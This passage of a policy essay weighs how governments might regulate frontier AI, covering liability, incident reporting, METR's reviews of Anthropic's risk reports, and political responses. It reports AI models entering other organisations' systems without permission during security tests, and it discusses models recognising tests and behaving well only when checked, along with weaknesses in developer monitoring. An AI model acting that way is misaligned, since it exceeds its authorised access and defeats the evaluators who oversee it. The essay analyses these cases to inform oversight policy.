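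Others have also compared AI with aviation. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reports that an AI pioneer called in the Financial Times for governments to treat AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. But those industries have quite different rules. A drug company has to show in trials that its product is safe and works, while an aircraft maker mostly has to show that a design meets detailed engineering standards, many of them written after crashes. Nobody has comparable standards for whether a model is aligned, so for now an AI regulator would have to work more like a drug regulator, judging each model by how it behaves in tests.

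The FAA's experience also shows why it matters who does the testing. It let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei would allow private organisations to test AI models under government licence. If AI developers choose and pay the testers, this system could fail in the same way.

David Sacks prefers product liability. People harmed by a product can sue its maker, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. This requires no agency, approval process or opinion about extinction, so even people who distrust every developer warning can support it. According to Constantin, European Union law will treat standalone software as a product from 9 December, with strict liability, so victims need not prove negligence. But the EU also has the AI Act, so it uses liability alongside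 regulation. Its liability law also compensates only individuals, and would not help a company attacked by somebody else's AI.

Liability works badly for extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, and for disasters that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of damage. The average damage is $50 billion, so society would gain from preventing the disaster for any amount below that. But the company can't lose more than $500 billion, so its average loss is only $5 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

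Developer warnings would be useful in ordinary liability cases, though. In many American lawsuits the victim has to show that the maker could have foreseen the harm, and a company whose chief executive has published essays about that harm would struggle to deny that it could. The victim wouldn't need the narrow hearsay exception from the Williamson case, because the federal rules of evidence let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it. Sacks's complaint that an approval process would replace liability doesn't apply to Amodei's latest plan, which keeps liability.

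### Believing the warning and ignoring the advice

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says but still wants other people to write the law. He thinks good intentions are easily compromised when so much money is involved, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He also cites Lina Khan's point that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible with the powers it already has. Karpf thinks the warnings justify government rules and enforcement, but not a larger role for the people who issued them in deciding what the rules should be.

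The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against the use of AI in surveillance and war, reached a similar conclusion two days after Amodei's September essay. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says that people can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should take them seriously about the danger. Greer wants strict rules that hold companies responsible for harm they have already done, without undermining open-source models or protecting the largest companies. She says lawmakers should listen to independent experts and the communities AI affects most.

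Greer treats the executives' statements roughly as Justice O'Connor treated Harris's confession, believing the part that hurts the speaker and discounting the part that may help. That lets her distrust the executives and still take their word for the danger, which she couldn't do if she trusted nothing they said. Her concern for open models is harder to reconcile with the warnings, since the fear of biological weapons is a reason to keep some models' weights private.

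An episode from this autumn supports Karpf and Greer. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and it leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. One critic, Nathan Calvin, thought the bill would also make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's models. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and in November he wrote that states should be free to set stricter rules. The draft is evidence that Anthropic's legal proposals sometimes protect Anthropic, and outsiders could object to it at that stage only because it leaked.

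Excluding the companies altogether would also be a mistake. Legislators learned from Anthropic that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some frontier models. The law can require companies to disclose such facts while leaving the choice of threshold to people who don't sell AI.

### Evidence that others can check

A record of what a model did is easier to check than a developer's fear. This is the best reason to prefer laws that produce such records, because they gradually make trust in the developers less important.

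Incident reporting is the simplest example. Carson wants companies to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, as airlines and banks must report theirs, and to preserve the underlying logs. Without the logs, investigators would have only the company's own summary.

Anthropic's experience this summer shows how much an outside reader can help. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

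Records also let outsiders test a company's explanation. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration caused the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals, then later retreated from this. An independent investigator with the same records could have determined whether the letter was right. But raw incident counts can mislead, because a company that searches 481 million records will probably report more incidents than one that hardly looks. A regulator therefore also has to know how thoroughly each company searched.

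Embedded evaluators can examine things that no incident report would contain. METR's work on Anthropic is the fullest public example, although its access and its freedom to publish have varied a good deal. In February Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May METR (2026) published its original review, which said the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

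Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models pose little risk of catastrophe. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case they might behave well only when someone is checking.

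Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

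This is far more useful to a legislator than Coxon's posts or Hubinger's 10%. It is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but worrying about their successors, because a safety case that rests on limited abilities weakens as models get stronger. It also points to better monitoring as something a law could require. However, the review was lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their text, though it made no cuts.

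METR had much better access for its November work but could tell the public less about what it saw. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic reports that it had updated this threshold since February. When a company sets its own threshold, changes it and decides whether its models have crossed it, someone else needs to check.

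METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the missing evidence mattered. Readers therefore have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the evidence themselves.

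Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret too, so secrecy is not necessarily a flaw. But, as Karpf points out, banks admit supervisors because the law makes them, and the supervisors are backed by the threat of heavy fines. He expects embedded evaluators without such backing to become either future employees of the companies or outmatched juniors, because Anthropic pays even new staff around $400,000 a year. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

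In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that these ties haven't silenced it, but a reader who suspects bias will notice that METR ultimately agreed in both autumn reviews that the risk was low. Giving the same records to a team with no such ties would be a good test of bias. After Enron, Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2002 by barring accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and making auditors wait a year before taking certain senior jobs at a client. It could write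 similar rules for AI evaluators and let a government examiner read everything the public can't.

Whistleblower protection helps when the evidence exists but the company won't share it. Coxon wrote that senior colleagues were more frightened in private than in public. If they have seen something specific, they need to be able to tell an official what it was without losing their jobs or shares. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a catastrophic danger, but its special protection is for people whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who found the same evidence while making a model faster might have to rely on more general laws. Wider protection would cost the public almost nothing, and it would let frightened employees give officials documents instead of estimates of the risk.

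### What governments have done

President Trump responded to the same warnings by calling the danger a "HOAX". On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, he posted repeatedly on his Truth Social about the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he compared this idea to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. He considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

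Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He took their support for it as a reason for suspicion, while VandeHei and Allen, who also found it strange, took it as a reason to believe the companies.

Fifteen days later Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the first auditors may have to start without them. Still, Trump obtained a promise of outside audits even though he calls the danger a hoax, which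 suggests that people can agree on some precautions without agreeing about extinction.

An accord that companies can leave has the weakness that Amodei sees in self-regulation, which is that a single company could break ranks.

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December, not counting the ban that Sanders and Casar want. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.

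The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, combines several of the ideas above. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. This would address Karpf's complaint that evaluators lack legal force. It would also create the liability Sacks wants, but with a regulator, which he opposes. Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the act passed. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would start in autumn 2028, about a year after the date by which Amodei fears AI agents could take over the internet.

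Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton quotes two academics who disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation of AI, and doubts that enough Republicans would join the Democrats to override it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate on safety.

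The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the warnings more seriously. On 30 November he called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, in a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact could in principle deal with the race between countries, which no national law can. But the G20 cannot enforce its agreements. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September. Britain could require incident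 reports from companies operating there without waiting for other countries.

### What the warnings did to public opinion

Most Americans wanted AI regulation well before Coxon resigned. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Warnings could hardly raise that figure much further, but they could still lead people to support stricter laws or to care more about the issue when they vote.

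Parthasarathy told Stanton that voters in November's midterm elections had shown they were unhappy about AI. That may be true, but they had several reasons to be unhappy, including lost jobs, higher electricity bills and the data centres being built near their homes. The election results can't show how much of that unhappiness came from Coxon's posts.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about extinction make readers somewhat more worried about extinction. The experiments did not compare a warning from an AI developer with the same warning from someone else. A worried reader may also still oppose a particular law. A better experiment would give randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to a chief executive for one group, a former employee for another and a university scientist for a third, and then ask whether they support incident reports, licences and a ban. The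 results might well show that the chief executive's name lowers support for licences, because some people, like Trump, become suspicious of a law when they hear the companies want it.
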